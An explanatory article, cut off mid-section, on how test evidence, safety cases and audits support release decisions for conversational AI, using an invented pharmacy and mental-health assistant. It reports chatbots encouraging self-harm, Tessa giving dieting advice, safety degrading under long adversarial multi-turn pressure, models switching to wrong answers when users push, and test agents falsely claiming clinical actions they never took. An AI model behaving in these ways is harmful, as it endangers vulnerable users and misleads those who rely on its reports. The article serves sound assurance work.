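# Auditing and assurance of conversational AI: how test evidence supports release decisions

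## The basic terms of release decisions, safety cases and audits

Assurance of conversational AI means giving other people justified confidence that a chatbot or voice assistant meets its makers' claims. It matters most just before a release, when a team has tested a new version in hundreds or thousands of conversations and found a few failures. Someone must then decide whether to release the version, release it with restrictions (for example, to adults only or without its memory), or hold it back.

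The table alone is not enough to decide that. Two failures in 600 conversations may be fine for an assistant that recommends films but unacceptable for one that advises on medicines. The number also means little unless somebody has defined which failures count, checked whether the test conversations resemble real ones, and set the company's limit on failures before seeing the results. Most terms in this field exist to distinguish these issues.

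An invented example makes the terms easier to follow. A software company sells a chat assistant to a chain of pharmacies, whose customers ask it about their prescriptions. The new version remembers earlier conversations. The company worries that in a long conversation the assistant will lose track of which medicine the customer means and advise a double dose to make up for a missed one.

### Why the conversation is the unit of testing

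A language model is a trained program that takes in text and produces text. A conversational system is the whole product that the pharmacy's customers use: the model, the instructions the company wrote for it, the memory, the filters that block certain messages, tools such as a stock database, and the interface. Two products can run on the same model and behave quite differently, and a team can change a product's behaviour overnight by editing the instructions without changing the model. A test result therefore applies only to the version of the system that was tested. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early report on how to justify the safety of advanced AI, considers a broader "macrosystem" of AI models, non-AI software and humans. In the pharmacy, the humans would include the pharmacist who takes over when the assistant passes a question on.

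When a customer types a message, the software usually gives the model its instructions, anything retrieved from memory, and the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. The new reply then becomes part of the input for the next one. *Thinking While Speaking* (2025), a paper on voice agents, lists problems that single-question tests therefore miss: failures to track context, mistakes about what a word like "it" refers to, inconsistency, and errors that build up over a conversation. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews experiments that left out or condensed the assistant's earlier replies and found that those replies can carry errors forward. If the pharmacy assistant confuses two tablets in its third reply, it may base dosing advice on that mistake in its seventh.

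Behaviour can also shift gradually, without any single reply that looks like the point where it went wrong. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses the term persona drift for models' tendency to move away from their provider's specified personality as an interaction goes on. It cites one study that found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself, and another that found drift particularly in conversations with vulnerable users or about the model's own nature.

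*Drift No More?* (2025) defines a related notion, context drift, as a gradual departure over turns from behaviour that fits the goal of the conversation, and gives a way to measure it. At each turn *t*, the model under test and a reference model (a larger one, for example) receive the same history. Each assigns probabilities to the possible next replies, *q*ₜ for the tested model and *p*ₜ for the reference. The measure is

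*D*ₜ = *D*ₖₗ(*q*ₜ ‖ *p*ₜ),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. It stands in for drift and does not show whether a reply is correct. In the paper's experiments the divergence did not grow without limit, so a tester cannot simply assume that every extra turn makes matters worse. Someone has to run the long conversations and look.

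The conversation is therefore the natural unit to pass or fail. In a multi-turn test, testers evaluate a conversation of several exchanges rather than a single prompt and reply. The user is often a simulated user, a language model instructed to play someone such as a tired parent who mentions two medicines early on and much later asks about "the white ones". If the system has memory, the tester may also have to supply earlier conversations, since what a customer wrote last week can affect today's reply.

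The grader is the person or model that decides whether a conversation passed or failed. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a rule in which a judge model scores each finished conversation from 0 to 5 on context retention, topic continuity, reference consistency, follow-up quality and memory accuracy. The conversation passes if its overall score is at least 3.0 and its context retention score is at least 2.0. A conversation therefore fails if the assistant forgets too much of what the user told it, even if the overall score is high.

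### Evaluation, assurance, safety case, audit, certification, sign-off

Evaluation means running tests and scoring the results. The software company runs 600 test conversations about missed doses, and the grader marks two of them as failures. An evaluation measures only how often the tested version failed on the conversations in the test.

Assurance includes more than testing. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word to accountancy and describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process, product or organisation. A test run alone lacks the communication. The pharmacy chain needs it because it took no part in the testing and wants to know whether it can rely on the company's claim about double doses.

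A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and setting. The wording goes back to British defence procurement, and the Ministry of Defence still asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" in the *Safety Case* entry of its online glossary. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. For the pharmacy, the scope might be adult customers using text chat in English, with a pharmacist on duty to take over. The objective would be a limit on how often the assistant gives double-dose advice. The evidence would include the 600 transcripts and the grader's instructions, and the argument would explain why those transcripts show that the assistant stays within the limit with real customers.

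Buhl and colleagues add two features that distinguish a safety case from an ordinary test report. First, the reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Second, the argument must show that the system is safe enough, not just describe how it was tested. The pharmacy chain could accept the statement "We tested with the best available methods" and still not know whether the assistant is safe enough. A safety case concerns one system, whereas a safety framework is a developer's standing policy for handling risk across all its systems.

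An audit is an examination against stated criteria. The UK government guide describes one common kind, the compliance audit, as a review of whether an organization follows internal policies, external regulations and, where relevant, legal requirements. An auditor at the software company might check whether the limit on double-dose advice is dated before the first test, or whether the team ran only the 600 conversations or picked the best 600 out of 900. The auditor is checking whether the company did what its documents describe, and whether that meets the criteria.

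Certification is a formal statement, usually after an audit, that something conforms to a standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. UKAS, the British body that accredits certifiers, has been accrediting firms to certify organisations against it. The pharmacy chain could learn from such a certificate that the software company manages its AI work as the standard requires, but not how often the new version gives double-dose advice.

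Sign-off is the recorded decision by an accountable person to release, release with conditions, or withhold. In the usual sequence, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator makes the "go/no go" decision. In the pharmacy chain, the decision might fall to the chief pharmacist, who releases the assistant on condition that it refers every question about missed doses to a person. The risk that remains after that safeguard is the residual risk, and a named person must accept it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use the safety engineers' term "risk owner" for the person who decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it.

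### Checks by the developer, the customer and an outside party

The developer usually checks the system first and sees the most, because it has the logs, the instructions and the people who wrote them. Standards bodies call this a first-party check. In a second-party check, the customer tests the product before accepting it. The pharmacy chain, for example, might run its own conversations using the medicines it stocks and the questions its counter staff hear every day. It knows the setting better than the developer does, but can see less of how the system works internally.

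A third-party check is done by someone who neither built nor bought the system. The UK government guide describes a growing market of assurance providers for organisations that have no in-house team or whose team cannot do everything they need. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out policy for that market. An independent audit is a third-party check in a strict sense, an examination against stated criteria by a party with no stake in the result.

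Whether a check is an audit does not depend on who performs it. An outside laboratory can run an evaluation that is not an audit, and a company's internal audit department can carry out a real audit that is not independent.

### Where safety cases come from

Safety cases developed in British industries where one failure can kill many people. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces them back to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, which led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959 and its revision in 1965. This legislation introduced licences and a required safety case. Railway regulations followed in 1994, during privatisation and after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment. In 1996 the Ministry of Defence made safety cases essential in buying defence systems. Carmakers became more interested in safety cases with ISO 26262, an international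 standard for vehicle safety. Over this period British regulators moved from prescribing technical requirements towards setting goals, and left manufacturers and operators to show that they had met them.

AI developers and government institutes took up safety cases in 2024. *Safety Cases* appeared in March. In August AISI, the UK government body now called the AI Security Institute, announced a research programme on safety cases and cited two early uses. Anthropic had written "affirmative cases" into its plans for more capable models, and Google DeepMind had made a safety case one of its levels of protection for deployment. By February 2025 developers had released more than eleven safety frameworks, and *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, proposed using safety cases to put those frameworks into practice. In February 2026 Anthropic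 rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to include Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all the models it has deployed. The version that took effect in July 2026 also contains procedures for external review.

Most of this work concerns catastrophic risks from the most capable models. Buhl and colleagues note that developers could also use safety cases for other risks. A pharmacy's software supplier, for example, could write one about the risk of double doses.

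### From hazard to decision

The work that leads to a release proceeds in order through hazard, criterion, test, estimate, argument, record, audit and decision. A hazard is a condition or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm, here the double-dose advice. Feakins and colleagues distinguish it from risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The same bad advice carries more risk with a blood thinner than with a vitamin tablet. Before testing, the team sets an acceptance criterion for each hazard, which is a measurable result that a release must meet. The software company might require 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2 percent of conversations about missed doses end in double-dose advice.

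The team then estimates the system's failure rate from the number of failures in the tests. Two failures in 600 conversations is an observed rate of 0.33 percent, but a system with a somewhat higher true rate could easily have produced the same result by chance. It is safer to report the upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level. For two failures in 600 independent conversations, the 95 percent upper bound is just over 1 percent, so the version meets the criterion.

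The upper bound depends on the conversations being independent. If the company wrote 100 scenarios and ran each of them six times, the repeats resemble one another and provide less information than 600 separate scenarios would. The effective sample size is the number of independent conversations that would provide as much information as the related conversations that were run. When it is well below 600, the upper bound rises, and the version may no longer pass.

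The company uses the estimate to argue that the assistant is acceptably safe for these customers. Safety engineers often draw such arguments in a standard notation. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step in the argument if they were true. For example, real customers might misspell the names of their medicines, which the simulated users never did. The company also keeps the system version, the transcripts, the grader's instructions and a record of changes made along the way, so that an auditor who was not there can retrace the work.

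The accountable person then considers the safety case and the auditor's findings and decides whether to release the assistant. The decision covers one version in one setting. If the company later swaps the model or lets the assistant remember more, someone has to judge whether this is a substantial modification, which is a change to a released system large enough that its risks must be assessed again. If it is, the team reviews the hazards again.

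## Stating what must be shown before release

Before testing a system, a team should write down what the system is, how it could hurt someone, what it must do instead, and how often it may fail. Suppose a company plans to release to the public a general-purpose assistant that remembers earlier conversations. The company worries that a user will chat for a long time about ordinary things, then disclose suicidal thoughts and get a bad response.

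### Describing the system

A system description covers the version, model, instructions, tools, filters, languages, intended users and the uses the company rules out. It also covers what the system keeps in memory and for how long. The invented assistant offers text chat in English to adults, can search the web, and has a filter that displays a crisis line. The company rules out using it as a therapist or a crisis service.

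The description should include the instructions because they can change the results substantially. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. Some of the chatbots' instructions gave the user's age and told the model to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. With those instructions, the failure rate across the study's safety criteria was 24.9 percent, compared with 43.3 percent without them. However, the rate of failure to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 percent, so better instructions can lower the average failure rate without reducing the worst hazard.

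Memory matters for a similar reason. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short notes a model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT uses them in later conversations when there is a serious concern.

Suppliers can also change a system after its designers have tested it. Researchers built Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, with funding from the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), and studied a version that chose from prewritten replies. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. Within a few exchanges, its advice went from "healthy eating habits" to losing one to two pounds a week on a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot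 offered dieting advice* (2023). NEDA took Tessa down less than a day after receiving her screenshots.

Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a feature in 2022 that used generative AI to write new answers. Its founder told reporters that NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told NEDA about it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, as it was originally labelled, because it already used an AI algorithm to judge the tone of users' messages. If NEDA and Cass had both signed a description stating whether Tessa could write its own replies, they would probably have found their disagreement before a user exposed it.

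Ruling out a use does not stop people from trying it. Mock and colleagues cite a finding that nearly one in five American teenagers and young adults use AI for mental health advice, although most chatbots are not designed for it. The invented company must therefore expect some users to disclose suicidal thoughts, even though it says its assistant is not a crisis service.

### Finding the hazards

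The team records hazards in a hazard log, a running list of each hazard's causes, ratings, requirement and owner. Complaints are an easy source of entries. Seven months before Maxwell's conversation, the head of another eating disorders association had sent NEDA screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks over chips. The wording soon disappeared from Tessa. If someone had logged the hazard as "gives diet advice to people with eating disorders", testers would have had a reason to look for other examples.

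Reading transcripts also takes little time. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that seven reviewers checked the chatbot Tessa's early conversations, which contained 52,129 user comments, in at most 60 hours over six months. The reviewers found that prewritten praise could reinforce harmful behaviour. When one user said they had felt best about their body when they were underweight and could see their bones, Tessa called it "awesome" that they could recognise a moment of confidence.

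Court cases are harder to use because they consist mostly of allegations. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion chatbots on Character.AI. She alleged that her 14-year-old son died by suicide as a result of extensive and intimate interactions with the chatbots (Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). In May 2025 a federal judge allowed wrongful death and several other claims to proceed (Bloomberg Law, *Google, chatbot maker to face bulk of suit over teen suicide*, 2025), but she did not rule on whether they were true.

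The parties settled before a court could decide the case. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, an app company's review of court dockets, dates the agreement in principle to January 2026 and the final dismissal to 15 October. Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy three days earlier, as its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) confirms. As of 25 October 2026, Moen had found no case in which a court held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

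An allegation is still enough to add a hazard to the log, because a hazard only has to be possible. The team can test whether its own assistant behaves as the complaint describes, but it can't learn from the complaint how often that happens. The Garcia ruling also suggests hazards outside the model. In Moen's account, the judge treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in it, and pointed to the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools.

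Conversation logs give firmer evidence of what happens in long exchanges. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. One died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The researchers confirmed by hand 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent.

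Those percentages are a poor guide to how often a new assistant would fail, since the users came forward because they had been hurt and most of the chats were with the older GPT-4o. They are still useful for deciding which failures to put on the list. Researchers can also turn such chats into tests. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses 677 conversation histories from 18 users' transcripts to test newer models.

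Developers sometimes disclose a weakness themselves. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes a 2025 statement by OpenAI that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. OpenAI gave the example of a chatbot that correctly points a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks its safeguards. The invented company is worried about almost the same failure.

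Experts can add hazards that have not yet caused a known incident. Moore and colleagues cite one project that used a user survey and expert workshops to list 21 psychological harms, and another that drew on practitioners to list 15 ethical risks of therapy chatbots. For SAFE-Teen, twelve clinicians helped write scenarios and turn them into 22 safety criteria over 11 rounds of review. Legislators also add hazards, as California's have with suicide and self-harm.

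A structured method helps find hazards that everyone has overlooked. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies try System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts map who or what controls each part of a system and ask how each control action could lead to harm. For the crisis-line filter, they would ask what happens if the crisis line fails to appear, appears when nobody needs it, appears too late, or disappears too soon. The paper suggests starting with one or two people and a single threat.

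### Rating severity and likelihood

Severity is the worst harm that could credibly follow, which for the invented assistant is a death. Likelihood is easier to rate when split into how often the situation arises and how often the system then mishandles it. Tests with simulated users can estimate only the second.

A company can estimate how often a risk comes up by sampling real conversations from an earlier version. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Simulations* for Ash, a mental health assistant whose maker employs most of them. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six (1 percent). The rate would probably be lower for a general-purpose assistant.

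Raters need written definitions of each severity level, but they will still disagree. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, had two trainee clinical psychologists rate how serious the user's condition was in 94 messages. The trainees gave the same rating to 59 messages and came within one level on 89. A team should keep such disagreements in the log because they show where the definitions are weak. It should also be wary of scoring risks by multiplying severity by likelihood, because this can rank a rare death below a common annoyance.

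### Writing requirements that a grader can check

A requirement states what the system must do about a hazard. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) studies VERA-MH, an open-source evaluation with five questions that suit the invented assistant. The questions are whether the chatbot detects possible risk, clarifies the risk when needed, guides the user to human care, keeps the conversation supportive, and recognises the limits of AI.

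Lyu and colleagues went further by working with the two trainees to write rules that software can apply. In a crisis, for example, the reply must include a recognised crisis resource. The team then revised the rules and reworded the prompt that extracts facts from each conversation. The stricter system blocked or replaced 16 percent of replies, up from 6 percent, on 500 borderline health prompts chosen because most of a panel of safety models had judged them harmless. Most of the increase came from the reworded prompt.

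Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises evaluators to count both harm and over-refusal as failures. For example, an assistant that refers everyone who says "this homework is killing me" to a crisis line has not met the requirement.

Some requirements concern the order of events. Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues (2026), in *All Required, In Order*, who work for two AI companies, propose a method called OIP–SCE (Obligatory-Information Phase Structured Compliance Evaluation). Clinicians divide a conversation into phases, such as confirming a patient's identity or explaining their insurance cover. For each phase *j*, the evaluator records the turn at which it first starts, *s*ⱼ, the turn at which it is first properly completed, *e*ⱼ, whether it passed, and the evidence. The conversation as a whole passes only if it meets two conditions:

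- **Coverage:** every required phase passes.
- **OrderSafe:** for every safety-critical pair in which phase *i* must come before phase *j*, *e*ᵢ < *s*ⱼ.

A phase can be conditional, such as one required only after a particular answer. Because the earliest start of a phase is used, a step taken too early still counts as premature even if the assistant corrects it later.

The paper applies the method to two conversations. One is a staged interview in which a doctor takes a history from a patient with a cough. The only safety-critical rule is that the doctor must ask about urgent warning signs before proposing tests. All the required phases appear in order, and the conversation passes.

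In the other example, an AI agent phones an insurer to check a patient's coverage for two drugs. The agent completes every required phase, but the call fails because coverage comes up at turn 42, before the identity check finishes at turn 52. A grader scoring one reply at a time could have passed every reply.

The paper misses a second violation in its published numbers. Another safety-critical rule requires the agent to finish checking whether the drugs are on the insurer's approved list before it asks about restrictions on them. The paper reports that the call satisfied this rule, but the questions about restrictions start at turn 90 and the approved-list check doesn't end until turn 99. The agent probably dealt with the drugs one at a time, so separate phases for each drug might remove the conflict. The call fails either way, but the error shows why software should compute the result and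 why clinicians should try out their phases on real conversations. Two conversations are also too few to show how reliably the method catches failures.

If a user disclosed suicidal thoughts, the invented assistant would have to complete three phases before returning to the earlier topic: acknowledge the disclosure, ask about immediate danger, and offer human help. A ban on encouraging self-harm fits this scheme less well because it concerns something the assistant must never do, so it needs a separate check.

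### Choosing an acceptance criterion

The simplest criterion is an absolute rate, such as "fewer than 1 percent of conversations fail". Outsiders can understand it and work out how many people the failures would affect. The easiest way to game it is to choose a favorable denominator. In their wider audit of 20,000 Ash conversations, Stamatis and colleagues found three involving self-harm in which the user received no crisis resources. Those three are 0.015 percent of all the conversations, 0.38 percent of the 800 that an AI judge had flagged, and 3.75 percent of the 80 confirmed cases that Ash's safety classifier had missed.

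Stamatis and colleagues found no failures in the random sample of 600 conversations and gave an upper bound of 0.50 percent on the failure rate. But only six of those conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. With no failures in six conversations, the 95 percent upper bound is about 39 percent. A release criterion about such disclosures therefore has to use the number of conversations that contain them as its sample size, rather than the total number sampled.

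A company can instead require that the new version be no worse than the current one. The company runs the same tests on both, so a quirk in the simulated users is less likely to determine the result, and the comparison can detect a change like Tessa's. But if the current version is unsafe, the new one could meet this criterion and still be unsafe. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that safe responses had improved by 50 percent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, without giving the starting rate. A relative gain of that size could mean a rise from 60 to 90 percent, or from 40 to 60. Teams can also game this criterion by running too few tests to detect a difference, or by accepting a small decline in every release. Five releases that each lose one percentage point lose five points in total, so the comparison should include a fixed older version.

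"No worse than a trained human" is an appealing standard when the system replaces people. NEDA was closing its helpline when it promoted Tessa, and it could have asked how helpline workers would have answered Maxwell. A fair comparison gives people and the system the same conversations and does not tell the graders which replies came from the system. A company could still skew the result by choosing tired or poorly trained people, or by measuring something that chatbots do well. Moore and colleagues cite a study in which participants rated chatbots' replies as more empathetic than therapists', but a chatbot could be rated more empathetic and still miss a user's disclosure of suicidal thoughts.

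For some failures, such as giving a suicidal user instructions for a method, the only defensible limit may be zero. Testing cannot prove that a failure never happens. After 300 independent conversations without one, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still about 1 percent. If the rule is "no failures in the test", the easiest way to pass is to test less. Teams may also be tempted to explain failures away. Stamatis and colleagues instead counted all three of Ash's failures, although clinicians noted unusual features in each.

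Any of these criteria becomes worthless if the team sets the threshold after seeing the results. Suppose the team finds seven failures in 600 independent conversations, which gives an upper bound of about 2.2 percent on the failure rate. It could then make the system pass by setting the limit at 2.5 percent or discarding a few failures as unrealistic. To prevent this, the team should date and lock the threshold before testing, along with the definition of failure, the denominator, the number of conversations and the permitted exclusions. Lyu and colleagues similarly used one set of 294 conversations only for description, because it had influenced a rule, and kept the 500 borderline prompts for confirmation. Tessa's early reviewers had no threshold or scoring guide, so they could find bad replies to fix but had no basis for a pass or fail decision.

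### The invented assistant's hazard-log entry

The company chooses an absolute rate. Its entry, written before testing, reads as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Release candidate with its instructions, memory, web search and crisis-line filter; text chat in English; adults |
| Hazard | A user discloses suicidal thoughts late in a long conversation, and the assistant misses the disclosure, fails to guide the user to human help, or encourages self-harm |
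| Possible harm | Delayed help, injury or death |
| Possible causes | Safeguards weaken over many turns; memory omits an earlier warning sign; the user speaks indirectly or refuses help |
| Evidence | OpenAI's 2025 statement; chat logs studied by Moore and colleagues; simulated conversations run by Mock and colleagues |
| Severity | Highest level |
| Likelihood | Disclosure: assumed to occur in 1 in 1,000 conversations. Mishandling after disclosure: unknown until tested |
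| Requirement | Whenever a user discloses suicidal thoughts, acknowledge it, ask about immediate danger and offer human help before returning to another topic; never encourage or enable self-harm |
| Acceptance criterion | The assistant fails in fewer than 1% of conversations in which a user discloses suicidal thoughts, shown at 95% confidence |
| Owner | Head of product safety, by name |

The company must choose the 1 percent limit itself, because statistics cannot determine it. If the assistant handles a million conversations a month, 1,000 of them will include a disclosure at the assumed rate, and a 1 percent failure rate means ten people a month get a bad response. The company has to explain why it would accept ten and not one. Cost may be part of the reason, because supporting a 1 percent limit takes 299 independent conversations without a failure, while supporting 0.1 percent takes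 about 3,000. If the company chose 1 percent because of its budget, the log should record that.

The figure also depends on what counts as a failure. The chatbots tested by Mock and colleagues failed 52 percent of the time on indirect suicide risk, whereas Ash passed in all six cases in the random sample. The systems and users differed, but so did the criteria for passing. The SAFE-Teen criteria covered whether a chatbot recognised the risk, asked the right follow-up questions and helped the user find support, while the Ash audit checked whether crisis resources appeared. A limit of 1 percent could be very hard to meet under one definition and fairly easy under the other. A single rate also counts a forgotten follow-up question the same as encouragement to self-harm, so the company may need a separate, stricter limit for the latter.

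Lyu and colleagues show one way to record such a judgement. Their software blocked many harmless exchanges, mainly because it treated uncertain cases as dangerous. They measured this drawback and presented it to the two trainees with alternatives. Both chose to keep the cautious setting, and one confirmed the choice in writing. The invented company could likewise show clinicians and people who have lived through a suicidal crisis what limits of 1 percent and 0.1 percent would mean in practice, and file their answers and objections with the entry.

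## Choosing multi-turn tests that match the intended use

The invented assistant's hazard log lists the chance that it mishandles a disclosure of suicidal thoughts as "unknown until tested". To estimate that chance, the team could send every version the same list of messages, have a language model play the user, or pay people to play the user. It could also replay real conversations from an earlier version, or release the assistant to a few customers and monitor it closely. These tests can give very different failure rates for the same system, so the team should first decide what claim it wants to make and then choose a test that can support it.

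### Why single-question results do not carry over

The simplest test grades the answer to a single question. Three studies from 2026 suggest that this answer poorly predicts the rest of the conversation.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three publicly downloadable models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier (a model that labels text as safe or unsafe) judged every reply. For the first six replies, each side wrote two alternative messages at every turn, and the researchers followed every branch. The number of branches soon becomes unmanageable, so for longer conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths for each model and request, up to the assistant's 51st reply.

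| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Llama-3.2-3B would have scored perfectly on a single-question test of both requests. But the study covers only two requests and three fairly small models. Few real users pursue a harmful request for fifty turns, so the study's rates are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The design also can't separate the effect of conversation length from the effects of repeated pressure and the assistant's earlier concessions. Blunter requests probably don't explain the decline, because the classifier labelled more of the simulated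 user's messages safe as the conversation went on. However, it may have missed requests that had become indirect.

Models also lose reliability with users who are not hostile. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, built a "stick-or-switch" test from multiple-choice medical questions. The model first chooses between the right answer and a wrong one. If it chooses correctly, the user suggests another wrong answer and the model must stick or switch, and so on until the wrong answers run out. The score after *T* turns is

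*C*(*T*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*s*ᵢ(1) × *s*ᵢ(2) × … × *s*ᵢ(*T*)],

where *n* is the number of questions and *s*ᵢ(*t*) is 1 if the model gives the right answer to question *i* at turn *t*, and 0 if it doesn't. A single switch to a wrong answer makes the whole product zero. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly at each of three turns. It ends with a score of 73 percent, even if it would have scored 80 percent with all the options in front of it at once. Each step is easier than the original question, but the chances of error add up.

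The researchers call this loss the conversation tax. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 14 of 17 models did worse when the options came one at a time, and accuracy fell by an average of 16.4 percentage points. When the researchers removed the right answer, so that the model should have kept answering "none of the above", the average fall was 32.4 points. On a set of published clinical cases, GPT-5.2 lost 2.3 points when it should have kept a right answer, but 29.5 when it should have declined to choose. A team that tested only whether the model keeps correct answers would have missed the larger drop.

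A model trained never to change its mind would score perfectly on sticking to its answers, but it would also keep a diagnosis when a patient mentioned a new symptom that should change it. Guo and colleagues therefore also measured how often models moved from "none of the above" to the right answer when the user suggested it. Models often accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, as high as 50 percent.

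The third study, *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses Japanese conversations based on 67 medical ethics guidelines. The researchers ran 2,345 three-turn conversations on each of 22 models, and two other models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Claude Opus 4.1 stayed above 9 throughout, while several models specialised for medicine ended below 4. One of these, II-Medical-32B-Preview, averaged 4.85, compared with 6.40 for the general model it is based on. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a medical model is safer than a general one.

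Liu and colleagues stopped at three turns to limit costs and make comparisons fair, and because 74 percent of the conversations in their larger collection had ended or reached their harmful goal by then. They did not test conversations of five to seven turns. The questions also became more harmful with each turn, so the fall in scores reflects that change as well as the longer conversations. To isolate the effect of the earlier turns, a team can ask the same final question with and without them.

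The length of test conversations depends partly on budget. The model usually processes the whole conversation again before each reply, so *n* replies require processing roughly *n*(*n* + 1)/2 turns of text if turns are about equally long. Fifty replies require 85 times as much processing as five (1,275 turns against 15), although providers can reduce the cost by storing text that the model has already processed.

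Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) note in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that newer multi-turn tests tend to have five turns, partly because people can still label conversations of that length reliably. They recommend checking these short tests against longer, clinically realistic ones. Short tests can miss problems that appear later in a conversation. In OpenAI's 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the number of earlier messages rose, while the October version stayed steadier. Anthropic reported only overall rates for a similar test, apparently of 15 turns, so readers cannot tell whether replies got worse towards the end. A team can take its test lengths from real logs, run most tests at common lengths, and keep a smaller set for the longest conversations.

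### Fixed scripts

In a fixed script, such as those in JMedEthicBench, the user's messages stay the same whatever the assistant replies. Experts have to write and check the script only once, and a team can then run it on every new version for little more than the cost of generating the replies. Because every version gets identical messages, scripts are good for checking whether a change has improved or worsened the assistant's performance on known cases.

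Scripts are much weaker at testing a real exchange. If the assistant asks "Are you safe right now?" and the next scripted message is about train tickets, the conversation no longer makes sense. The test can show that the assistant asked the question, but not whether it would have understood the answer. A script can also make a model look safer than it is. Morrin and colleagues point out that a fixed set of prompts becomes less useful for testing models once developers train them on it. A team should keep some scripts private and replace them from time to time.

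### Simulated users

A simulated user can answer the assistant's questions. The tester sets its character, its goal, and which facts it should reveal and when. A team can run thousands of these conversations in a day, so most of the human work is writing the characters and reading enough transcripts to check that the simulated users behave as intended.

*PatientAgentBench* (2026) uses simulated patients to test health assistants that can use tools. Between 56 and 99 percent of conversations passed its clinical safety checks, depending on the assistant. Some assistants claimed to have taken clinical actions without making the required tool calls. A tester who looked only at the text could easily believe these claims, so the test has to include the tools and their logs.

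The conversations should come from the hazard log. MATRIX, a 2025 test framework for clinical chatbots, derives its simulated patient conversations from a hazard analysis. For the invented assistant, one possible cause in the log is that memory omits an earlier warning sign. To test this, a simulated user would mention suicidal thoughts in one conversation and, a week later, ask how many tablets are in a standard packet. The team can also check the log for causes that no conversation tests.

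The main weakness is that simulated users don't behave much like people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 airline and retail tasks with a customer service assistant, and compared them with 31 simulated users on the same tasks. For each habit, such as showing annoyance or giving an order number straight away, they compared the simulated users' rate, *M*, with the human rate, *H*:

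score = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

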